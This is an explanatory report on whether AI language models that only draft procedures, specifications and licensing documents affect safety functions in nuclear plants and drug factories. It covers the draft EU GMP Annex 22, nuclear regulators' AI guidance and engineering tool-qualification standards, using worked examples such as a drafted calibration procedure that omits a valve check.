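# When an AI That Only Drafts Text Becomes Part of a Safety Function

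## Safety functions, tools and AI-written drafts

US nuclear power plants adopted AI language models on a large scale in 2026, mostly to search old records and help with paperwork. An October IEEE Spectrum article, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had had the chance to use AI in their work and that most had done so. The IEEE Spectrum article also said that the models behind the two products it covered, NIVA and Nuclearn, "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

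Many organisations that run dangerous plant generally keep AI out of decisions that could get people hurt, but let it draft procedures, specifications and reports for qualified staff to read and sign. Whether this keeps AI from affecting plant safety depends on what engineers mean by a safety function and how much such a function relies on documents.

### What the plants use AI for

NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, comes from the Californian start-up Atomic Canyon. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that three industry bodies, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the Nuclear Energy Institute and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, chose the firm through a competitive solicitation and helped develop and validate the tool. At its August launch, NIVA was mainly a search tool. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant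 for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes one part that uses regulatory guides and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and another that finds relevant operating experience and lets the user ask about it. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the answers carry citations that staff can check.

Nuclearn, a company in Phoenix, sells something closer to a writing tool. Its founders, Brad Fox and Jerrold Vincent, told Nuclear Engineering International in *Working smarter in nuclear* that customers use the platform to "write and validate procedures", and that one team had halved its procedure preparation time. Vincent said the user is always in control, "verifying the output, editing as needed, and reviewing before submission". Nuclearn also advertises automating "safety documentation" in its product description.

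Some of this paperwork determines whether a regulator must approve a change. Under a US rule known as 50.59, a plant that wants to change its equipment or procedures has to work out whether it first needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Staff determine whether the rule applies, then screen the change, then carry out a full evaluation if the screening calls for one. In *Automating 50.59s with AI (and some other Engineering tasks too)*, slides now on the NRC's website, Fox rated AI as deployable today for the first two stages. He was more cautious about the evaluation, where he found it hard to bring a model up to the rigour of human engineers. But mistakes in the easier stages matter too, because a change that is wrongly screened out never gets a full evaluation.

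Licensing is moving the same way. The Department of Energy has described using a tool from the company Everstar to convert a preliminary safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor into NRC licensing documents. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the tool produced a 208-page chapter in about a day, while the department estimated that a team of people would need four to six weeks. An expert reviewer found the chapter consistent with "a Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue that engineers expect to revise. Plant staff also build their own tools. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) reported thousands of documented uses of AI at the operator Southern Nuclear, some of them in maintenance.

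Vendors insist that these tools do not run reactors. When Diablo Canyon in California installed an earlier Atomic Canyon product, the company's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told reporters there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now", as quoted in The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear* (2025). Maureen Zawalick, a vice president at Diablo Canyon, called the product a "copilot" and said it was not a "decision-maker".

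"Nowhere near operations" is accurate in that nobody has connected these products to a pump or a control rod, but it fits less well for their text, which ends up in procedures that people at the plant act on. The next NIVA module will bring the text closer to operations. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a presentation for EPRI, lists "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions" among the module's uses. Atomic Canyon intends the module to suggest likely points of failure and take staff through a problem step by step, with citations for engineers to check before anyone touches the equipment.

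### A trip and its paperwork

A safety function is an action that brings a hazardous process to a safe state or keeps it there. Equipment, a person, or both can carry it out.

In this example, whose numbers are invented, a steel vessel with an electric heater inside normally runs at 60 bar, and its walls can withstand 100. Three pressure switches sit on small pipes leading off the vessel, and each one opens an electrical contact at 75 bar. Once two of the three contacts have opened, a relay circuit cuts the power to the heater and opens a relief valve, and the pressure falls. Engineers call this a high-pressure trip. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes the same pattern for protection systems in general, in which a sensor detects the unsafe condition, electronics process the signal, and actuators put the equipment into a safe state. The process industries usually call such a combination a safety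 instrumented system.

The safety function is the action of turning off the heat and opening the relief valve before the pressure reaches 100 bar. Several documents support it. A requirement specifies what the trip has to do and how fast. A calculation puts the set point at 75 bar, which leaves room for inaccurate switches and for the seconds the relief valve takes to open. Procedures cover testing and maintenance of the parts. There is also a safety case, which the *Glossary of terms* from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify the safety of an installation at each stage of its life.

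An error in these documents can make the safety function fail, even though the documents cannot switch off a heater themselves. If someone writes 105 bar in the set-point document where the calculation gave 75, the technicians will set the switches to 105, every part will pass its test, and the vessel may burst before the trip acts.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the basic international standard in this field, IEC 61508, treats mistakes in documents as a possible cause of a safety function's failure, but does not treat documents as parts that perform the function. Its introduction to the standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Lifting the cover more than 5 mm must cut the motor and apply a brake, and the blade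 must stop within a second. According to the IEC, how dependable this function is depends on all the equipment necessary for it: the interlock, the circuit, the motor and the brake. The list does not include documents. A few paragraphs later, however, the first two causes of dangerous failures that the IEC names are incorrect specifications and omissions in the safety requirements.

ONR defines a safety measure more broadly, as "anything that delivers, or contributes to the delivery of, a safety function", including human actions. It also has a term for human actions that could contribute to an accident if someone does them wrongly or leaves them out. Much maintenance would fit that description, and maintenance staff work from written procedures.

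### How sure is sure enough

Some safety functions need to be more dependable than others. In the blade example, the interlock has to be more dependable if a failure could amputate a hand rather than bruise it, and if an operator lifts the cover many times a day rather than less than once a month. Engineers express this as an integrity level, a grade that sets how much rigour an item needs according to how much depends on it. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. The car industry has its own scale, ASIL, and aviation grades software by level.

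For a function that rarely has to act, like the trip, each SIL corresponds to a band of probabilities that it fails when called on. SIL 1 allows a failure rate between one in ten and one in a hundred, and each further level is ten times stricter. Suppose each pressure switch has a probability *p* = 0.01 of being dead when the pressure rises. The trip needs two working switches out of three, so the sensing side fails if at least two are dead:

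3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.0003

That is three failures in ten thousand demands, which is within the SIL 3 band, even though each switch alone fails once in a hundred. The heater relay and the relief valve would add their own failures, but three switches are clearly more reliable than one. This improvement depends entirely on the assumption that the switches fail independently.

The arithmetic suits parts that wear out at random. It is of little use for a wrong set point, which is wrong on every demand, and nobody can look up how often engineers write one. For such faults, the standards mostly rely instead on rigour in the work, through prescribed methods, records and independent checks. Higher integrity levels require more rigour.

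Much of that checking is called verification. ONR defines it as confirming, for example by objective evidence, that someone carried out an activity "as intended, specified or stated". Testing a switch against its set point is verification, and so is checking a draft procedure against the design documents before signing it, though the evidence in the second case is largely that the engineer read the draft attentively.

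### Parts that run and tools that have gone home

A relay in the trip circuit is a component because it has to operate when the pressure rises, and it can stick at that moment. A tool does its work beforehand and may be switched off by the time anything goes wrong at the vessel. Examples are the compiler that translated the trip's software into machine code, the spreadsheet that calculated the set point, and the test rig that calibrated the switches.

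A tool's mistake can remain after the tool is no longer in use, however. The spreadsheet can put a wrong number into the design, and a faulty test rig can pass a switch that should have failed. Engineers have known this for decades, so they grade their tools by whether a fault could introduce or hide an error that nobody catches.

Here a drafting AI means a language model whose only output is text that a person reads, edits and approves before it takes effect. Nuclearn's procedure writing and the Everstar licensing chapter both fit this definition. A search assistant also fits when its answers go into such a document. In engineering terms, a drafting AI looks like a tool because it does its work beforehand and is not involved when the plant needs protecting. However, it is unusual for a tool because it produces ordinary prose, which people already have habits for judging.

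### Where the sentences come from

A language model builds text a piece at a time. Given everything written so far, it computes a probability for every possible next piece (a word or part of one), picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of all those steps:

P(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ) = P(*w*₁) · P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) · … · P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)

Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of human writing, then adjust it with ratings and with tasks that have checkable answers. The second stage pushes the model towards correct answers, and current models are correct very often. But the first stage alone is enough to make the wording good on any subject, whether or not the content is right. A person who writes like an experienced maintenance engineer usually is one, and a person with a poor understanding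 of the plant tends to reveal it through a vague verb or a misnamed valve. Reviewers rely on such signs, mostly without noticing. A model's errors, however, are worded as confidently as the rest of its text.

In an example from his own trade, Fox asked Claude Opus 4.1, a strong general model of 2025, for a 50.59 screening of a turbine valve test that a plant had not performed. The model set out four screening questions in the right vocabulary, about design functions, procedures, evaluation methods and unusual tests. By Fox's reading, the industry guide has two screening questions, and the model had mixed up separate phases of the process. He warned that such examples "look good on the surface". Newer models may well get this one right. Fox's remedy was to split up the job, with more than 80 separate model calls for the applicability stage alone and further calls to challenge the result. Even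 then, he answered "Maybe" to his own question about technical rigour.

His co-founder was more confident in the interview: "Our AI doesn't hallucinate because it's grounded in context." He meant that the system retrieves real documents from the plant's files and shows where each citation came from. Retrieval helps against invented facts. It helps less when the draft leaves out a fact, because a missing fact has no citation for the reader to check.

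### The missing valve check

In an invented case, each pressure switch has a small isolation valve between it and the vessel. To calibrate a switch, a technician shuts the valve, applies pressure from a hand pump, notes the pressure at which the contact opens, adjusts the switch if necessary, and opens the valve again. The old procedure ends with a check that the isolation valve is open, which a second person has to confirm.

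The plant is converting all its procedures to a new format. A drafting AI gets the old text, the manufacturer's manual and the house style guide, and produces a clean draft with fewer steps. It combines the last few lines into one, "return the switch to service", which leaves out the valve check, though every remaining sentence is true. A qualified engineer who has calibrated many of these switches reads the draft, corrects a part number and signs it.

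Most technicians will take "return to service" to include opening the valve, and for months nothing goes wrong. Then one of them is called away in the middle of the job and leaves it shut. The switch has no dial, so operators in the control room can't tell a shut valve from an open one. The same technician does all three switches that day, working from the same page, and leaves all three cut off from the vessel. The trip will not act if the pressure rises, and the figure of three in ten thousand no longer applies.

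People left valves shut by mistake long before AI drafted any procedures. Eight minutes into the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators found that two valves in the emergency feedwater lines were closed, most probably since a test two days before. A human writer could have dropped the same line from the calibration procedure, and a different engineer might have put it back.

The AI can be seen as outside the safety function because it had no connection to the vessel, a technician left the valves shut, and a qualified engineer had approved the procedure. But the trip depended on the check, and the check depended on a line of text that the AI dropped, so the AI can also be seen as part of the function. Which view is right depends largely on how likely a reviewer is to notice a missing step in a well-written draft, and how much the plant relied on the reviewer to notice when it decided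 the AI needed no assurance of its own.

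## Keeping AI out of high-consequence decisions

In this report, exclusion by consequence means barring AI from decisions whose failure could cause serious harm, while allowing it elsewhere under human review. Under this rule, an organisation does not have to estimate how often a reviewer would miss an error that could cause serious harm.

The clearest written version of this approach comes from drug manufacturing, where EU rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) govern how factories produce, test and document medicines. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates, opened a consultation on PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a six-page addition to those rules. A group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, while the US and British medicines regulators observed, according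 to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026). Factories outside Europe that export to the EU would also have to follow it.

### The scope clause

The inspectors limit the annex to AI in critical applications, meaning those with "direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity". This would include a model that accepts or rejects products on a packing line. For such uses, they allow only models that are static (they no longer learn once in service) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). The manufacturer must also approve the test criteria in advance and test the model on data that was not used to train it.

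Language models usually fail the second condition, because they choose each piece of text according to probabilities. The inspectors also state that generative AI and language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". They may be used in non-critical work, but a person with adequate qualification and training should always be responsible for ensuring that the output suits its purpose. The other principles in the annex "may be considered where applicable".

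Determinism is an odd property to focus on if the worry is a bad draft, because consistent output is not necessarily safer. A developer can make a language model nearly repeatable by having it always pick the most probable next piece of text, but that model might still omit the valve check from the calibration procedure every time.

Repeatability matters more for testing. Drapeau describes a system's validated state as a claim that the system in use tomorrow will be close enough to the one that passed its tests yesterday. A factory that rents a language model from a vendor may not be able to make that claim, because the vendor can change the model or its hidden instructions at any time.

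### Less testing of the model, more control of the person

Clause 3.3 of the draft covers models that inform a human operator's decisions. If the manufacturer has reduced its testing of such a model, it should include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's intended use. The operator's training and consistency should then be "monitored like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 adds that the manufacturer should keep records of the human review. Depending on how critical the process is and how much the model has been tested, this may mean "a consistent review and/or test of every output from the model".

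Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, writes in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* that the manufacturer may test the model less if the reviewer becomes a documented and monitored part of the process. He considers the monitoring harder than the testing because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

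Some invented numbers show what the trade involves. Suppose a plant has an AI redraft *N* = 1,000 procedures, that a share *e* of the drafts contain a serious error, and that reviewers miss a share *m* of those errors. The number of faulty procedures that go into use is then

*N* × *e* × *m*

If one draft in 50 has a serious error and reviewers miss one error in ten, two faulty procedures get through in every 1,000 drafts. If reviewers miss four in ten, eight get through. To get back to two, the plant would need a model that makes a serious error in only one draft in 200. A plant that has measured neither the model's error rate nor the reviewers' miss rate cannot tell whether it has made a good trade.

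Under Clause 4.3, a model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer also has to know how well that process performed. Drapeau points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human processes. For procedure writing, the manufacturer would need to know how often human authors leave out an important step.

However, these clauses are part of the rules for critical applications. A language model that drafts documents in non-critical work comes under the looser wording "may be considered where applicable". A manufacturer could therefore combine an untested model with an unmonitored reviewer if it classed the work as non-critical.

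### Still a draft

The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, when Bhandari's article appeared. The consultation had closed on 7 October 2025 after drawing about 1,300 comments. At a meeting in February 2026, trade associations asked for more flexibility, including the option to use language models in critical applications if a robust risk-based framework supported it. The regulators replied that they had no position yet on these points, according to the meeting notes (EMA, 2026).

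EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented their evidence on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. EMA's questions for the workshop, listed in its *Good manufacturing practice*, are mostly about guardrails, which are controls around a model that prevent, detect or contain its errors. EMA asked how reliably guardrails stop fabricated data and wrong recommendations, how much human oversight a manufacturer would still need with guardrails in place, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of the two would be enough. It also asked about uses where deficiencies are hard to detect but could seriously affect a patient, which is also the difficulty with the missing valve check.

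EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the Commission a final text, and schedules the inspectors' last meeting of the year for 25 and 26 November. Drapeau suspects that the ban will soften, because he thinks regulators would not spend two days gathering evidence on guardrails for a technology they did not intend to reconsider. He adds that EMA has not said it will reconsider.

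### Consequence against autonomy

The nuclear regulators of Canada (the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, or CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) have taken a more graded approach. Their *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sorts AI systems by how much a failure would matter and by how much the AI does without a person.

| | The AI informs a person's decision | The AI decides, with little or no human involvement |
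|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | People can verify the output before anyone acts on it, and need a robust process for doing so. Example: aids for designing or maintaining safety systems | People may not have time to verify the output, so the AI has to work properly or more robust systems have to make up for its failures. Example: AI-optimised control and protection |
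| Failure has little or no effect on safety or security | Developers may have more flexibility | Operators have to maintain the AI and control changes to it, as people may have less time to step in |

An AI that drafts the calibration procedure belongs in the top left box because the procedure is for maintaining a safety system. The engineer's signature keeps it in the left-hand column but does not move it to the bottom row. The regulators warn that an unrevealed error by an AI in that box could significantly affect safety, and they call for robust verification of any output.

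The regulators also suggest three questions for classifying an AI system. Could it put a fault into the software? Could it overlook a fault that is already there? And do people have another way to verify its output? Engineers ask much the same questions in tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is trustworthy enough, for a stated use, that people can drop or reduce checks on its output. The regulators note that nuclear standards already cover the software tools engineers use to build safety systems, and recommend these standards at least as a starting point.

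Even a use that looks harmless can affect safety. The regulators give the example of an AI that analyses maintenance data from a plant's turbines and recommends less maintenance. The turbines might then trip more often, and each trip would shut down the reactor and place a demand on its protection systems. Turbine maintenance is not usually considered a safety function, but more frequent demands will cause more failures in a protection system that has a fixed chance of failing on each demand.

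According to its disclaimer, the joint paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance. In December 2024 the three regulators were considering another joint paper, according to briefing slides from the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024). But on 5 November 2026 the September 2024 paper was still the only one by the three on NRC's page about its international work on AI. In Britain, a March 2026 route map from ONR (2026) rates the risk of deploying AI by the same two measures, autonomy and the consequences of failure.

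OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* records that the three regulators also took part in an international exercise on AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the participants wanted several different barriers for high-stakes decisions. One option was to check the AI's output against a physics model or a set of fixed rules. That is easier for a temperature reading than for a paragraph of a procedure, which another person usually checks by reading it.

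### The argument for leaving the drafting AI alone

Neither the inspectors nor the vendors have set out in full why a drafting AI should need no safety assurance, but the practice seems to depend on an argument like this:

1. An AI can cause harm only through a decision.
2. A drafting AI takes no decisions.
3. A qualified person takes them, by approving or rejecting the draft.
4. That person would catch a serious error.
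5. So the drafting AI needs no safety assurance of its own.

Harm can occur without anyone deciding anything, and the main evidence for this is the standards for engineering tools. A compiler makes no decisions, yet engineers grade it by what could happen if it got something wrong. In the calibration example, the technician forgot to open the valves rather than deciding to leave them shut.

Whether a drafting AI makes decisions depends on what counts as a decision. The AI that left out the valve check determined what the technician would read, though few people would call that a decision. The law offers some guidance, because legislators have had to define when a system's output matters to a decision that a person formally makes. The EU AI Act, for example, considers whether a system materially influences the outcome, a broader test than whether it makes the decision.

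The third premise, that a qualified person decides, can be false in a given workplace. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to the manufacturer Purolea, which had used AI-generated specifications without adequate review by its quality unit. The premise holds where a qualified person reads each draft and has the authority to reject it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the reviewer would catch a serious error. Bhandari describes a client, a European drug company, whose AI tool read reports of deviations (departures from approved procedure), proposed a risk rating for each and drafted the corrective action. The quality team approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable. A periodic review then compared the ratings by site and found that the tool had rated all of one site's deviations medium or low, although some should have been high.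 The developers had trained the model on data from a sterile manufacturing plant, but this site did packaging. When a report lacked words the model had learned in training, such as "sterile", the model gave it a low score.

This is one consultant's account of one client, but the reviewers probably would not have caught the error by reading more carefully. They saw one result at a time, and the error was visible only when a few months of results were compared side by side.

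Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a US research organisation, expects something similar in nuclear safety reviews. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026), he argues that review changes gradually when people routinely see the AI's output before forming their own judgement. If the AI flags no problem, they may then take that as evidence that nothing is wrong, even when the AI was unable to detect the problem. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to stop looking when it reports nothing, despite contrary evidence. CNSC, ONR and NRC also warn that a person who trusts an AI completely is "no longer an effective backup".

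None of this shows how often reviewers fail. Researchers can measure the miss rate by placing known errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers approve. But an average miss rate could be misleading if reviewers are worst at catching the errors AI drafts tend to contain. Evidence from other double checks is relevant here because a second check can become more likely to fail once the first has failed.

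Even if all four premises are true and the AI needs no assurance because a reviewer catches its errors, someone still has to provide assurance of the reviewer. Requiring less of a tool because a later check should catch its errors is known as credit for review, and a plant that takes this credit should be able to show that the check works. Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 require roughly that of manufacturers, but only for critical applications.

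### What the rule does well

A rule that keeps AI out of high-consequence decisions is simple to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a language model has any part in a critical application without having to judge how good the model is.

This is a considerable advantage while evidence about the models is so hard to get. Drapeau went through the tests in the draft annex and found four that are difficult to apply to a language model from an outside vendor:

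- The manufacturer has to show that its test cases were not in the training data, but it cannot inspect that data.
- It has to identify what led the model to an answer. If it asks the model, it gets more generated text, which may not describe how the model actually arrived at the answer.
- It has to set a confidence threshold below which the model gives no answer, but a language model can assign a high probability to wording that is false.
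- It has to control changes to the model, which the vendor may make without the manufacturer being able to see them.

If manufacturers cannot produce this evidence, keeping language models out of critical applications is a reasonable default. The nuclear regulators take a similar position at the highest level of their own scale, saying the consequences of failure may be so high that AI would be very hard to justify.

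The rule also keeps one person accountable. Drapeau says that a person can share work with a model but not a signature. After an accident, investigators know who approved the procedure, and that person has a strong reason to read it properly before signing.

Finally, the rule prevents an AI from acting directly on a plant or a product. A drafting AI cannot open a relief valve or release a batch of medicine. Its mistakes first have to get past a reviewer, and someone else might notice them in the weeks that may pass between a procedure's approval and its first use. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, says in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, that it may be more feasible to verify an AI's output in design and maintenance than during operation.

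### A ban on a technology

The industry complains that the draft annex bans a technology when it should control a risk. Drapeau argues that drug companies have long worked with variability. They validate biological assays whose results differ from run to run, and they employ people, who may reach different conclusions from the same information on different days. GMP manages human variability through training, procedures and monitoring rather than by requiring people to be deterministic.

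He also points out that the same language model can do jobs with very different risks. Naming the probable root cause of a new deviation needs much stronger evidence than finding and summarising old deviation reports for a human investigator. The draft rules out both uses if they are part of a critical application. Under the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, a company instead assesses in seven steps whether a model is credible for one defined use.

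The complaint is partly fair. The ban does account for risk, because it applies only to critical applications. But within those applications, it excludes language models whatever evidence a manufacturer provides, even if a model made fewer errors than the people it assisted.

But a risk-based rule only works if someone can measure the risk. EMA asked the workshop's experts for evidence that guardrails are reliable, including validation data, stress tests and failure analyses. Drapeau proposes qualifying the reviewer together with a particular model, version and task, which would also require tests that few companies have run.

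### Is drafting a specification critical?

Under either kind of rule, somebody has to decide which uses are critical, and this is especially difficult for drafting. For example, a language model might write a specification in drug manufacturing, which lists the tests a product has to pass and the acceptable limits for each, and a qualified person might then approve it.

The annex defines critical applications by their direct impact, but its glossary does not define "direct". Whether drafting a specification counts as critical depends heavily on that word. A manufacturer could argue that it does not count, because a draft has no impact until someone signs it. But the specification determines which batches reach patients. If its limit for an impurity is ten times too high, the laboratory will pass contaminated batches even if it makes no mistakes, much as in the example of the 105 bar set point.

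If human approval were enough to make a use non-critical, the ban would apply only where an AI acts without approval. The manufacturer would also be relying on the reviewer both to justify classing the drafting as non-critical and to catch the errors, without having to show that the reviewer catches them.

Clause 3.3 covers models that give input to a human decision, and it is part of an annex that applies only to critical applications. The inspectors therefore seem to have thought that a use can be critical even when a person takes the final decision. On that reading, a language model should not draft specifications at all, or a large share of a drug factory's other documents. Companies that already use language models for such work have an obvious interest in reading the annex to mean that a use is not critical if a person takes the final decision.

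The nuclear regulators' scheme avoids some of this difficulty, because an AI that helps to design or maintain a safety system counts as high-consequence no matter who signs the result. The scheme is less clear about other documents. Adelard says generative AI might write safety cases and "other documentation important to safety", among other things, for the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Institute, a British professional body, calls in a strategy for guidance on using generative AI for technical documents and safety cases. In a September 2025 plan for its own use of AI, NRC listed "generating first draft documents" under productivity, alongside sorting emails by priority.

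## How engineering standards rate a tool

Aircraft engineers had a similar problem with the word "direct" decades ago, when they were dealing with compilers. A compiler doesn't run in flight, so it has no direct effect on passengers, but one that mistranslates a single line of a flight-control program could cause an aeroplane to crash. Engineers dealt with this by working out how a tool's error could reach the aircraft and what would catch it first. Tool impact is the term for whether a fault in a tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one already there.

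Krauss, Rejzek and Hilbes (2015), in *Tool qualification considerations for tools supporting STPA*, cite a 1999 NASA survey on the certification of aviation software. Among respondents who had qualified their tools, 44% had found errors in development tools and 57% in verification tools. Krauss and colleagues add that these users would have missed the errors without qualification.

### Aviation

Makers of airborne software can follow DO-178C and, for their tools, its companion DO-330, both dated December 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts them as one way, but not the only one, to show that software meets the airworthiness rules, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

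Section 12.2 of DO-178C requires a manufacturer to qualify a tool when the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to the industry, likewise says the rule covers tools that achieve an objective "without their output being verified". A manufacturer that fully verifies a tool's output therefore doesn't have to qualify the tool, however bad it is.

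If the tool does need qualification, the manufacturer decides which of three criteria it meets. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification* gives them roughly as follows:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output is part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates some verification, so it could fail to detect an error, and the manufacturer also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing other verification, or a development process that could affect the software.
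- **Criterion 3:** the tool could fail to detect an error within its intended use.

The criterion and the software level together determine a tool's qualification level (TQL). Software levels run from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to D, where its effects would be minor.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
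| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the strictest tool qualification level and requires evidence of how the developer built the tool. For TQL-5, the user can qualify the tool alone by testing whether it does what it is supposed to do.

Criterion 2 is the least obvious. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains it using a main principle of DO-178C, which is to put several verification filters in a row. A program that checks whether source code follows the company's coding rules meets criterion 3 if the manufacturer claims only that the code follows the rules. If the manufacturer also argues that the checker is so thorough that another check can be skipped, that removes a filter, and the checker meets criterion 2. For software at levels A and B, this raises the qualification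 level from TQL-5 to TQL-4, even though only the manufacturer's reliance on the checker has changed.

A filter is valuable because it can catch errors that another check misses. If two checks each miss one error in ten, and their misses are independent, one error in a hundred gets past both, compared with one in ten if either check is removed.

Pothon notes that a manufacturer without the evidence for TQL-4 can still use the tool by qualifying it at TQL-5 and limiting its claim to what the tool itself checked. In practice, this means putting the other filter back. The committee's members thought that automated tools could be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis, and wanted manufacturers to use them wherever a tool was at least as dependable as the manual work it replaced.

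### General industry

The edition of IEC 61508 in force, from 2010, sorts software tools into three classes, which are described in *IEC 61508*, a set of slides for the certification company UL Solutions (EL-Sayed, 2024). A T3 tool, such as an optimising compiler, produces output that can contribute directly or indirectly to the executable code of the safety-related system, including its data. A T2 tool, such as a static analysis tool that looks for faults in code without running it, supports testing or verification, so it can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one. A T1 tool, for which the usual example is a text editor, produces nothing that can contribute to the code, even indirectly.

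The user has nothing further to do for T1 tools. Krauss and colleagues explain that the user of a T2 or T3 tool needs documentation of the tool's behaviour and an assessment of the risks, and that the user of a T3 tool must also validate it or show a good record of past use. The railway standard EN 50128 has nearly the same classes.

EL-Sayed criticizes this scheme because users classify a tool by matching it to a description, and a T1 tool then needs no risk analysis or measures against its errors, even if those errors could affect safety. He also objects that the requirements for T2 and T3 tools do not increase with the SIL.

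The definition of T1 is odd when read next to its examples. T1 also includes requirements management tools that do not generate code, yet a requirement contributes to code indirectly, because a programmer writes the code from it. If the tool garbled a number in a requirement, the wrong number could end up in the program. The committee seems to have assumed that such errors don't count against the tool when a person writes the code. That is close to the premise that a qualified person would catch a serious error, and the class definition includes no test of that premise.

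The next edition is stricter. IEC closed voting on the third edition of Part 3, the software part, on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The contents list of the draft IEC circulated in February 2025 includes a new Annex H on confidence in software tools. The annex is normative, which means users have to comply with it. EL-Sayed described the scheme a few months before that draft, so details may have changed.

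In his account, the lowest impact class is for tools whose errors have "negligible impact compared to human errors". The middle class is for tools that look for errors in a safety function and could miss them. The highest, TIC3, is for automated transformation or generation tools that could introduce errors into a safety function. The user then rates how well the surrounding process would detect the tool's errors:

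- **TD1:** people or programs detect the errors on the tool's direct input and output.
- **TD2:** they detect them later, on data derived from the tool's input or output.
- **TD3:** neither kind of check is in place.

A third rating, from 1 to 4, covers the tool's impact on functional safety. Together, the three ratings determine the level of confidence the user needs in the tool, from TUS 1 to TUS 4. A TIC3 tool with an impact of 3 needs TUS 1 with TD1 detection, TUS 2 with TD2 and TUS 3 with TD3. At impacts 1 and 2, TD1 detection removes the need for qualification. The draft no longer allows this exemption at impacts 3 and 4, which cover the most important functions. The user still has to reach TUS 1 there, which takes little work and mainly involves a usage plan and user documentation.

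### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, covers tools in clause 11 of Part 8. The user first chooses a tool impact level. TI1 requires an argument that a malfunction of the tool could not introduce an error into a safety-related item or fail to detect one there. TI2 covers everything else. The user then rates tool error detection, which is the likelihood of preventing the tool's error or catching it in a later step. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers all other cases. The TD labels resemble those in the IEC draft, but they grade how strong the detection is, while the IEC labels mostly concern where in the process it happens.

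The result is a tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no further qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, the user picks qualification methods according to the ASIL of the item under development. At ASIL D, the highest level, ISO 26262 highly recommends validating the tool or using one developed to a safety standard.

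Siemens, which describes the 2018 edition, explains TCL1 as a "High level of confidence", but the rating doesn't measure the tool's accuracy. The user can rate a tool TCL1 either because its errors could not matter or because something would almost certainly stop them. In the second case, the confidence is in the checks around the tool, so the tool might be wrong half the time and still be TCL1. If the check is a person reading the output, the organisation must have someone check every output for as long as it uses the tool. If reviewers start to skim, the tool is no longer TCL1, even though its software hasn't changed. A vendor that advertised its drafting AI as TCL1 on these grounds would be relying on its customers to do the checking.

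### The route of an error

These schemes have a common structure. LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety* describes a classification phase, which establishes how much confidence the user needs in the tool, and a qualification phase, which provides it. In classification, engineers first ask whether the tool could put an error into the product or hide one, and whether anything would catch the error before it did harm. If an error could get through, the consequences of a failure then determine how much rigour the tool needs, through the software level in aviation and the ASIL in cars. IEC 61508 has so far been weak on linking rigour to consequences, which is one of EL-Sayed's complaints and something the draft edition addresses.

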